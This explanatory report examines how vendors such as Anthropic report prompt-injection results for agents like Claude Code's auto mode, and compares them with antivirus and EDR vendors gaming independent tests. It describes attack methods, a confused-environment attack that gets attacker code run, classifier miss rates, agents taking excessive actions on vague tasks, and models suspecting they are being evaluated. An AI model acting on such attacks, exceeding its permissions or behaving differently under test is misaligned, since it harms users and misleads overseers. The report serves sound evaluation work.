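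The attackers had optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, so every model in the table faced attacks designed for a different one. This may have favoured Codex, since text tuned to one Claude model should work better on another Claude model than on a rival's. On the other hand, Anthropic had every reason to fix Opus 4.7's weaknesses. The use of an older target seriously limits what can be concluded from the zero, because none of the attackers adapted their attacks to auto mode or the models it was protecting. A Claude model has previously looked stronger than it was for the same reason. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that the success rate rose dramatically once government testers wrote new attacks for it.

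Trajectory Labs also built its own connection to the Chrome browser and used it for both products. This made the comparison more even, but it left out the safeguards in the browser extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. Anthropic says readers should treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of everything that might protect a customer.

The product versions dated from 17 July. In a footnote to its 7 August post, Anthropic says OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. So the 5.83% was already out of date for Codex customers when Anthropic published it.

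### What zero out of 720 rules out

A run of 720 failures does not show that the success rate is zero. If every run has the same chance p of success and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^720. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%.

The runs were probably not independent. The ten runs of a scenario share a task and an attack, and a model that recognises the trick once will probably recognise it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always come out the same way, the test amounts to 72 observations, and the bound becomes

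p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4%.

The right bound depends on how strongly runs of the same scenario are correlated. With a correlation of ρ, 720 runs are equivalent to about 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, that is 131 runs, which gives a bound of 2.3%.

In *Ajar*, a later independent study of auto mode and four research defences, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the same proposed actions to auto mode in three separate runs, and any two runs agreed on at least 95% of the verdicts. This suggests that the bound is nearer 4% than 0.4%, although the evidence concerns only the check, not the model's own resistance. Sharma and colleagues also resampled whole tasks when they calculated their margins of error, because treating every test as independent would have counted one mistake many times and made the results look too precise.

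Both bounds account only for chance in drawing 72 scenarios from a larger pool of similar ones, so neither covers different kinds of attack that Trajectory Labs did not think of. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card for Opus 5 also shows no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, but attackers in Gray Swan's broader test succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

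### How much of the zero belongs to auto mode

Without auto mode, the Claude models already resisted all but about two of the attacks, so the result is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection. Even if auto mode had no effect, two successes spread at random over runs split evenly between auto mode on and off would both fall in the runs without it about a quarter of the time. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's check, which cut successful attacks on Codex from 137 to 42.

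Other tests measured the check more directly, using dangerous actions. In March, Anthropic used 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in Anthropic employees' real sessions, along with 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. For the August post, it planted a dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits, such as a request to clean up files that didn't specify which ones. Sharma and colleagues took simulated attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, made the agent propose the actions each attack needed, and recorded whether auto mode allowed them.

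| Test | What the check faced | Share it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real risky actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Excessive actions on vague tasks | 81% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Actions for 581 simulated attacks | 13% |

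As Ji and colleagues say, the 81% does not contradict Anthropic's figures, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. They also tested the spring version, before the improvements Anthropic describes in August. Part of the result comes from auto mode's design, since more than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never examines. But the classifier also missed 70% of the excessive actions it did examine.

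The other five figures are close enough together to suggest that the check misses somewhere between one in 20 and one in six dangerous actions. Such a check could still get a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test. If it missed one action in eight, for example, it would stop both of two successful attacks about three times in four. The zero is therefore not enough to tell whether the check misses some dangerous actions or none, and the difference would matter a great deal to a customer whose model failed to resist an attack.

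*Ajar* also shows that auto mode's permissiveness has a benefit, because it refuses fewer legitimate actions than stricter defences do. Auto mode allowed all the actions needed for 74 of 581 attacks, whereas the four research defences, which used the same Claude model to make decisions, allowed between 16 and 46 of 609. But on a common set of legitimate actions, auto mode refused at most 2.5% and the others refused between 5% and 32%, so people would be more likely to leave auto mode switched on.

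### The comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic claims more broadly that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests for approval. Users approve 97% of these requests, although most of the requests are probably harmless. In the study of 1,053 testers, people refused the planted command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

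This is good evidence that people are poor at recognizing dangerous commands, though it probably exaggerates how poor, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files at risk. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, accepts that auto mode beats constant requests for approval but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The study also tested only whether an obviously dangerous command was recognized, whoever had caused it, and an attacker who controls a web page would try to make the command look ordinary.

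Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people who used auto mode may have been doing different work. The sample contained only flagged sessions, so neither percentage shows how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

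The work with Apollo Research comes closer to a test by a determined opponent. Apollo showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo retested it on a second set it had not shown Anthropic. On the second set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the original miss rate on that set was 12%, the new one would be just under 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). Anthropic reports a fall from 12% to 7% over both sets combined, so most of the improvement seems to have carried over to new attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to attacks built to defeat the classifier and is not the miss rate in real use.

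### Commissioned tests and named rivals

A vendor that commissions a test on scenarios it has never seen cannot tune its product to them, so the result is more informative than one from the vendor's own test. But the vendor still chooses the tester and the date, and usually decides whether to publish the result.

The last choice affects the statistics, because the 95% bound assumes that the vendor would have published any result. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.4% and the runs are independent. A test of 720 attempts would then find no successes about one time in 18. A vendor that commissioned five such tests would get at least one result with no successes about a quarter of the time, and could publish only that one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but its customers cannot rule it out.

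Testers have commercial interests too. Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer*, a job advertisement, describes the firm as a stealth startup that works with leading AI companies. A tester might refuse to flatter a client to protect its own reputation, but a stealth firm has less reputation to protect. Apollo Research is better known, and it also sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot and invites other developers of such checks to get in touch. It gives no miss rates, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's post for the numbers from Apollo's tests.

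The tested versions of Claude Code and Codex probably did differ in robustness. Each scenario had ten runs, so the 42 successful attacks on Codex must have come from at least five scenarios. If the two products were equally robust, and each scenario that succeeded against only one of them was equally likely to succeed against either, the chance that all five would succeed only against Codex is 1 in 32. With five scenarios, the evidence for a difference is suggestive, and it is stronger if the successes came from more.

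OpenAI's own tests also found that GPT-5.6 Sol was vulnerable. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Because the attacks were different, these results neither confirm nor correct the 5.83% figure, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented a weakness. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an academic test of older models, also found Claude Code more resistant than Codex. Attacks succeeded in 16.7% of 30 cases against Claude Code and 23.3% against Codex, a difference of two cases. Claude Code also completed much less of its ordinary work.

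Naming a rival helps buyers because it gives a well-informed company a reason to check the claim. OpenAI has the skill to attack Claude Code and would gain by publishing a worse result. A vendor that compares its product only with its own previous version gives nobody that incentive.

### An attack from outside the sample

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs. He tried three variants five times each.

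Five runs are too few to give a precise rate. The 95% interval for the true rate is 15% to 95% for three successes out of five, and 28% to over 99% for four out of five. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Yet even 15% is well above 4%, the more pessimistic bound from the Trajectory Labs test. Both results can be right, because Rehberger built his attack for this product and kept the variants that were worth testing, rather than drawing it from the pool that the 72 scenarios represent.

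Some readers objected that this was not prompt injection, which strictly requires the model to follow instructions planted by an attacker. Here the model never did. The attacker arranged the surroundings so that the model's own reasonable steps led to harm. Willison accepted the objection and called it a confused environment attack. On that reading, the result does not contradict Anthropic's claim about prompt injection. But either way, a stranger's program ends up running on the customer's computer, and auto mode was supposed to block harmful actions whatever their cause. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

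Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and does not guarantee security. Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web's article appeared.

### What Anthropic promised

The reply is consistent with what Anthropic had already written in less prominent places. Anthropic ended the August post by saying that auto mode does not eliminate risk and that users should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March, it called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" and said that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

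Anthropic employees promoted the result in bolder terms. Willison reports that before the post came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic told an audience that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote on Twitter that they should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is Willison's term for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted material and can send information out. Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

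These statements commit Anthropic to different things. "No attack succeeded in this test" describes a July test, so no later attack can make it false. Wu's remark is about the product, but "pretty much" allows exceptions, so a single successful attack does not refute it. "Best effort" promises no particular result, so a successful attack does not break that promise. A customer who chose Claude Code because of the zero successes has a true statement about a past test but, if Rehberger's paraphrase is accurate, no commitment about future attacks. Grigg had noticed the same pattern in contracts for older security products.

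Anthropic says that the classifier is designed never to approve actions that leak data, but this is not a guarantee, because a model still has to recognise that an action would do so. Rehberger and Willison both recommend a sandbox instead, which isolates the agent from sensitive files and restricts its network access without relying on a model's judgement. Anthropic's engineers agreed in March that sandboxing was safe, but said that it took a lot of maintenance and that any task needing network access broke the isolation.

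In an update of 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It told users that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked", but did not mention a miss rate. It also said that the data in the August post are specifically for Claude Code, so the result of zero successes in 720 attempts does not show how well auto mode will protect users of the other apps.

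## How antivirus and endpoint security vendors handled product tests

Antivirus vendors advertised test scores long before anyone sold AI agents. Antivirus software is also a credence good, so customers learn little about its quality by using it. Independent laboratories test the products, often many at once, and publish the results under their own names. Vendors therefore have less control over these tests than Anthropic had over the one it commissioned for auto mode, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded. Vendors still found ways, most of them legal, to influence what buyers learned.

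### Qihoo 360's test version

In 2015 three European laboratories accused the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 of sending them a product that behaved differently from the one its customers used. Their joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, concerned the product's four engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. Every copy Qihoo submitted had an engine licensed from a rival, Bitdefender, turned on by default and Qihoo's own engine turned off. The version for Qihoo's main market had the opposite settings, according to Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results*. The laboratories said their data showed that customers' settings would give considerably less protection and probably more false alarms (quoted in The Register, 2015).

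The laboratories revoked all of Qihoo's certifications and rankings for the year. CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* reports that they did the same to Tencent, another Chinese vendor. Qihoo denied supplying different software and withdrew from the three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. The denial and the accusation may both be accurate, since the dispute was about default settings that any customer could change. But most customers never change them, so laboratories usually test products with their default settings.

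A laboratory can guard against being given a version prepared for the test by buying or downloading the product as an ordinary customer would. This works less well for an AI agent that runs on its vendor's servers, because the vendor may recognise the tester's account.

### Volkswagen's engines and models that suspect a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's small diesel cars broke clean air law. Since 2008, Volkswagen had fitted engines designed to run differently during an emissions test, so they passed and then polluted more on the road. Testing cars bought from a showroom would not have been enough to expose this, because the cars on sale had the same engines as the cars that passed. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, point out that regulators had full access to the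 cars and would have found the excess emissions if they had changed the test. They also cite reports that Fiat's emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, slightly longer than the 20-minute German test.

Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that a seller who knows the test can defeat any finite test. The seller can build a product that responds correctly in every condition on the test list and wrongly in all the others. It gets a perfect score, but if real use offers endless other conditions, it almost always fails there. A test sample is a good guide to real performance only if the maker built the product without knowing the sample. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest generating a new test each time, using each test on a single date, or hiding the test from the seller. Even hidden tests become less reliable with use, because each result reveals a little about them. Under the researchers'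 scheme, which adds random noise and reveals only a pass or a fail, n hidden tests can check roughly n² products before the tester has to replace them.

Keeping a test's contents secret does not help if the product can recognise that it is being tested, which is a concern with AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If training has made a model more careful when a task looks staged, even if no engineer intended this, attacks will succeed less often in a tester's made-up inbox than in a real one, and the model's score will be misleading.

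The 96% figure does not show that this happens, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. The institute was also studying alignment in general, not resistance to prompt injection. Testers could check whether it does by running the same injection in a crude mock-up and in a copy of a real working environment, then comparing the success rates.

### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

By the 2010s large companies were buying endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on laptops and servers and raise an alert when it looks like an attack. In early 2017 NSS Labs, a testing firm in Texas, was about to publish a comparison that included one of the best known, CrowdStrike's Falcon. CrowdStrike sued on 10 February to stop publication. A federal court refused to block it three days later, and NSS Labs published the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike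 Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017).

NSS Labs' report graded CrowdStrike's Falcon poorly. CrowdStrike said the testing was incomplete and that NSS Labs had obtained the software illegally (Dark Reading, *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*, 2019). In September 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, fellow vendors Symantec and ESET, and the industry's standards body under antitrust law, alleging a conspiracy to avoid independent tests. In May 2019, it reached a confidential settlement with CrowdStrike. According to TechTarget, NSS Labs retracted the Falcon results, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised. In December, NSS Labs (2019) announced that it had dropped the antitrust complaint.

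Buyers lost out whichever side was right. Either the test was faulty and a wrong result stood for more than two years, or it was sound and a lawsuit removed accurate information from the market. Because the settlement is secret, it is hard for outsiders to tell which happened. CrowdStrike's willingness to go to court over a test report is at least decent evidence that it expected customers to read such reports.

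### Licences that forbid comparisons

NSS Labs also objected to licence terms that ban testing without the vendor's permission. According to TechTarget, it said CrowdStrike was one of many vendors with such terms. Buyers could have treated a ban as a warning if only vendors with weak products used one, but not if bans were common.

The bans also affect academic researchers. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) compares four commercial antivirus products but calls them AV1 to AV4 because their licences forbid naming them in a published comparison.

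*Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that an organisation funded to help it decide what to buy. A team that included seven researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran four leading malware detectors on 3,536 files, of which 2,554 were malicious. Each product caught between 34% and 55% of the malicious files, and 37% of those files got past all four products. A revised version of the paper contrasts these results with an April 2022 round of testing by AV-TEST, in which 17 of 20 products received full marks for protection and the industry average for detecting brand-new malware was 99.8%.

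Part of the gap comes from the choice of files. Bridges and colleagues deliberately included difficult ones, such as files that work as two formats at once. They also tested no product that consults its vendor's cloud service while scanning. The low figures therefore don't prove that AV-TEST's were wrong. But the harder test showed differences that could help a buyer choose between products, whereas AV-TEST gave nearly every product full marks. The vendors had supplied licences on condition that any published results were anonymous, so only the organisation that paid for the test could act on those differences.

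### The testing standard and its critics

NSS Labs sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a standards body whose members include security vendors. A laboratory that follows AMTSO's standard must notify the organization and publish a detailed plan before testing starts, so that vendors can point out problems. NSS Labs said this was like giving vendors the answers before the exam. It also accused vendors of using the standard to lend legitimacy to laboratories that favoured their products.

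The case for advance review is stronger than NSS Labs acknowledged, since its own Falcon test was incomplete, and a reviewer might catch that kind of fault. But vendors have no reason to report faults that improve their results. A published test plan helps outsiders judge the test if it includes the scoring rules and how the laboratory obtains its samples, but it also helps vendors prepare if it includes the attacks. Laboratories still use the standard; AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists a test by the British laboratory SE Labs that covered CrowdStrike, Microsoft and ESET, among others.

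### How a MITRE round works

For several years, the most prestigious test of EDR products was the ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, an American non-profit that also maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. MITRE picks one or more real hacking groups and recreates their typical attacks in a laboratory network where the vendor has installed its product. In the detection test, MITRE's staff carry out the whole attack and record what the product shows at each step. Results range from nothing, through telemetry (a record that something happened, but no alarm), to alarms with increasing detail about what the attacker did and why. A separate protection test records the step at which the product blocks an attack.

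In the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK evaluations, vendors had a day after the first detection test to change their settings or add detection rules, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*. They could then retry steps they had missed, and MITRE labelled any detections gained this way. In *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, Palo Alto Networks advises buyers not to judge a product on those detections, because a real security team cannot replay an attack. The advice is sensible, though Palo Alto Networks also advertised that it had needed no such changes.

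MITRE announces in advance which hacking groups' attacks it will imitate, so Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluation a kind of open-book test. Lex Crumpton of MITRE says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors do not know which techniques MITRE will choose from the published scope. A vendor can therefore study a group's habits but not memorise the attack. MITRE also changes the groups each round, which makes detection rules written for one test less useful in the next but also means that scores from different years aren't comparable.

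### How vendors reached 100%

MITRE publishes the results of its ATT&CK Evaluations but names no winner. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that the exercise is not a competitive analysis and that vendors approach detection differently. One reasonable argument for this is that a company with three security analysts may want a few clear alerts, while one with fifty may want every detail. But buyers still wanted a score, and vendors willingly calculated their own from the results.

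CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of the round based on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps contained 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's result depends heavily on the unit and on what counts as a detection:

| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps detected, by CrowdStrike's count | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Substeps with any record | 152 of 174 (87%) |
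| Substeps with an alarm | 64 of 174 (37%) |

The lowest figure is not necessarily the fairest, since one early alarm may be enough to stop an attack and analysts would not want 174 of them. But a buyer who saw only the 100% would not have known about the other two figures. Other vendors made similar claims in 2023. According to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks called itself the only vendor with a perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft reported 100% by counting steps that their products had recorded without raising an alarm.

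A product can also detect every attack by flagging all activity, including harmless activity. MITRE began measuring false positives in 2024, and William Booth, who ran the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had detected 100% of attack activity with a false-positive rate of 90%. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* warned that such claims usually involve selective reporting, settings that no real company would use, or treating the exercise as a contest.

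The advertising continued the next year, when CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* fits the claim of no false positives, since it names three other vendors that blocked harmless activity. But the protection score came from only five tests that included an attack. MITRE had planned seven protection tests, dropped one, and used another to check for false alarms. A product that let 45% of attacks through would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of stopping all five.

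### Why large vendors left

Participation in MITRE's evaluations fell from about 30 vendors in 2022 and 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Microsoft had used its results in advertising as recently as December 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

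Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told the magazine that taking part took a lot of vendors' staff time. He also conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year and had let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse. A product manager at ManageEngine, another vendor, pointed to the new count of alerts and the addition of cloud systems. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, called the evaluations "vendor theater" that used huge resources for publicity.

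Palo Alto Networks's decision to skip the test gave buyers only weak grounds for suspicion. It had claimed perfect detection in the two previous rounds, so it could expect to gain little from a third and lose a lot from one bad result. The US Department of Defense backs the programme, which should make MITRE less dependent on vendors than a laboratory funded by their fees. But vendors choose whether to take part, and the test is much less useful to buyers if the largest vendors avoid it, so MITRE still had a reason to keep them content.

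For 2026, MITRE set up an advisory council and promised to change the scoring. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results", but gave no details of the framework. The changes look like a response to vendors' rival 100% claims. MITRE published the 2025 results on 10 December 2025 and had not published the 2026 results by the start of December 2026.

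Several vendors have joined a rival programme, SE Labs' PIVOT. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) names Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. SE Labs' staff imitate known attackers and follow each attack to its end, and analysts at Gartner and Forrester can examine the evidence before publication in January 2027. SE Labs first ran a private pilot, so a vendor that did badly in it could stay out of the public round without its customers knowing why.

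### Did products improve, and did buyers notice?

Average detection in the MITRE rounds was 75% in 2022, 73% in 2023 and almost 100% in 2025, according to Techzine. The departure of weak vendors may explain some of the rise, but at least three returning vendors must also have done far better than before. In 2024, about two thirds of the 19 participants detected less than half of the attack activity, which leaves roughly six strong performers. One of those six, Palo Alto Networks, did not return in 2025, so at most about five of the eight vendors that did return can have been strong in 2024.

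Their products may have improved, but MITRE had also changed the attacks and the way it assessed detections. Clancy himself says the evaluations are not a benchmark for comparing one year with another. There is slightly better evidence that products began to raise fewer alerts. Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful per scenario in 2025, the year after MITRE began counting them. But Forrester describes this as an industry-wide trend, so the test may have had little to do with it.

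The evidence on how buyers use test results is mostly indirect. Vendors spent heavily on preparing for the tests and advertising the results, which suggests they thought customers paid attention. But Forrester reports that many of the security staff it speaks to struggle to interpret the results, because there is so much data and MITRE does not say which outcomes are better. Customers without the time to work through the data are likely to rely on the vendor's own summary.

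## What agent vendors disclose: system cards and the AI Agent Index

Buyers of AI agents usually have no independent test results to consult, as antivirus customers did. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025, and found that 25 of the 30 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. A few large developers publish far more, mostly in system cards, which report the tests and risks of a model or agent. Their figures on prompt injection are detailed, but buyers cannot use them to rank agents from different companies.

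Agent vendors disclose less than economic theory suggests they would, because they choose their own tests and do not seem to lose many customers by staying silent. In theory, if buyers treat silence as a bad sign, every seller except the worst gains by publishing.

### What 30 developers published

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates that language models had found by searching the web. To qualify, an agent had to act with little supervision, handle general tasks and be available to the public. It also had to be prominent, for example by attracting at least 10,000 searches or coming from a company worth at least $1 billion. The final 30 were 12 chat assistants with tools (including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), five browser agents, and 13 enterprise platforms that companies use to build agents for business tasks.

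The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Seven of the researchers each took a category of fields instead of a group of agents, which helped keep the standard the same across companies. At least one colleague reviewed each entry. The team recorded facts about the agents only, not the language models inside them. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and only four sent substantive comments.

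| What developers had made public | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Compliance with at least one general security or privacy standard | 25 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| A company safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

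The AI Agent Index found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. It lists ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as the four agents with their own system cards, although a case study in the same paper counts only two.

The team found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, or 56%. Across all 1,350 entries, 227 were empty, which implies that about 92 of the other 1,110 were empty, or 8%. The developers documented prices, features and connections to other software fairly well, but safety badly. The enterprise platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, although they are the agents most likely to handle a company's records. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Manus and Moonshot each had information in one.

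### Breeze and Comet

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, offers a platform called Breeze, where customers create agents by filling in templates. HubSpot says PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the method or results. Buyers therefore cannot tell whether the testers tried prompt injection or whether they succeeded. HubSpot also documents compliance with SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect data, and with European and American privacy rules, but an agent could meet all of these requirements and still obey instructions hidden in an email.

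HubSpot may be silent partly because it doesn't know how robust its customers' agents are. Customers decide what data their agents can access and what events trigger them, and some agents then run in the background without asking for approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every setup, and its customers cannot inspect the model. This is closer to Grigg's market, where neither side knows the quality, than to Akerlof's, where only the seller does. No single attack success rate would hold for every setup, but HubSpot could publish one for a typical setup.

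Perplexity has less excuse for disclosing so little about Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, because it supplies the whole product. Comet carries out a user's task without stopping for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party test or benchmark result for it. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but not how well Comet resisted it. In 2025 outside researchers supplied some of the missing information by showing that text on a web page could act as a command to Comet, and that attacks hidden in links could extract data from connected services.

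### What an empty field means

The index covers public documents, mainly in English and Mandarin, and the researchers did not attack any of the agents. An empty field means they found no published information. The vendor may have run no test, withheld a bad result, or shared good results with large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The index therefore measures how much buyers can learn from public sources, not how robust the agents are. A full set of entries isn't evidence of robustness either, since Claude Code was also among the eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns.

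The index is also a snapshot from 31 December 2025. Several developers have released new models since then, and some of the 30 vendors may have disclosed the missing information.

Nearly all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a buyer whose vendor publishes nothing might consult the underlying model's system card. Staufer and colleagues warn that this can give false assurance, because safety also depends on the agent's tools, memory and permissions. The replays by Nguyen and colleagues support the warning, since most attacks stopped working when a different agent program ran the same model. The agent program can also make an agent more vulnerable than its model's card suggests, for instance by giving it tools that the model's developer never tested.

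### The system card for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. Seven of those pages cover prompt injection, and they report four tests.

The first test used a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. People competed to attack leading models in 28 scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic replayed these attacks on Opus 5. The coding test and the computer-use test, in which the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack program. The fourth test placed attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 simulated browsing environments.

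Anthropic ran some tests both with and without its safeguards, which were either the probes that scan incoming material or all of auto mode. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it acts.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Saved human attacks | 1 | Off | 0.2% chance of a success |
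| Gray Swan benchmark | Saved human attacks | 15 | Off | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
| Coding | Shade | 200 | Off | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | Shade | 200 | Probes | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | Shade | 200 | Off | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Computer use | Shade | 200 | Probes | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing | Professional red-teamers | 10 | Off | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |
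| Browsing | Professional red-teamers | 10 | Auto mode | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

This is unusually full disclosure, because Anthropic gives both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. With safeguards off, the coding and computer use tests have almost the same rate per attempt, 0.56% and 0.54%, but the successes came from a third of the scenarios in the coding test and from only one in the computer use test. The computer use test had 2,800 attempts, so 0.54% is about 15 successes. The attacker therefore succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts in the one weak scenario and never in the other 13. A customer whose work resembles the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than the 0.54% average.

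Anthropic also published unfavorable results. With safeguards off, browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, an older and more expensive class of model, in 71 of 129 scenarios. Anthropic could have omitted that result and reported only the figure for Mythos 5 with auto mode on, which was zero.

The browser test ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which never runs without safeguards. Customers who had not turned on auto mode had only the probes, and the card gives no browser result for that setup. They could tell only that their risk probably lay between 11 failures in 129 scenarios and none. Even for the result of no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.3%, if the 129 scenarios are a random sample of similar ones.

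Anthropic describes the attacker in the coding test, Shade, as adaptive, but Shade had adapted to earlier models, not to Opus 5. Anthropic then used it against Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios. As with the auto mode test of 720 attempts, an attacker that had learned from Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often. Earlier system cards included a bug bounty in which people attacked the new model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it released the card.

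However, the attacker had up to 200 attempts and could practise on the exact test scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The figures could therefore be too high or too low for a particular customer.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Three Claude models change places from one test to the next, even though one company tested them all and reported the results in one document. These are their attack success rates with extended thinking and no safeguards:

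| | Gray Swan benchmark (15 attempts) | Coding (per attempt) | Computer use (per attempt) | Browsing (per attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
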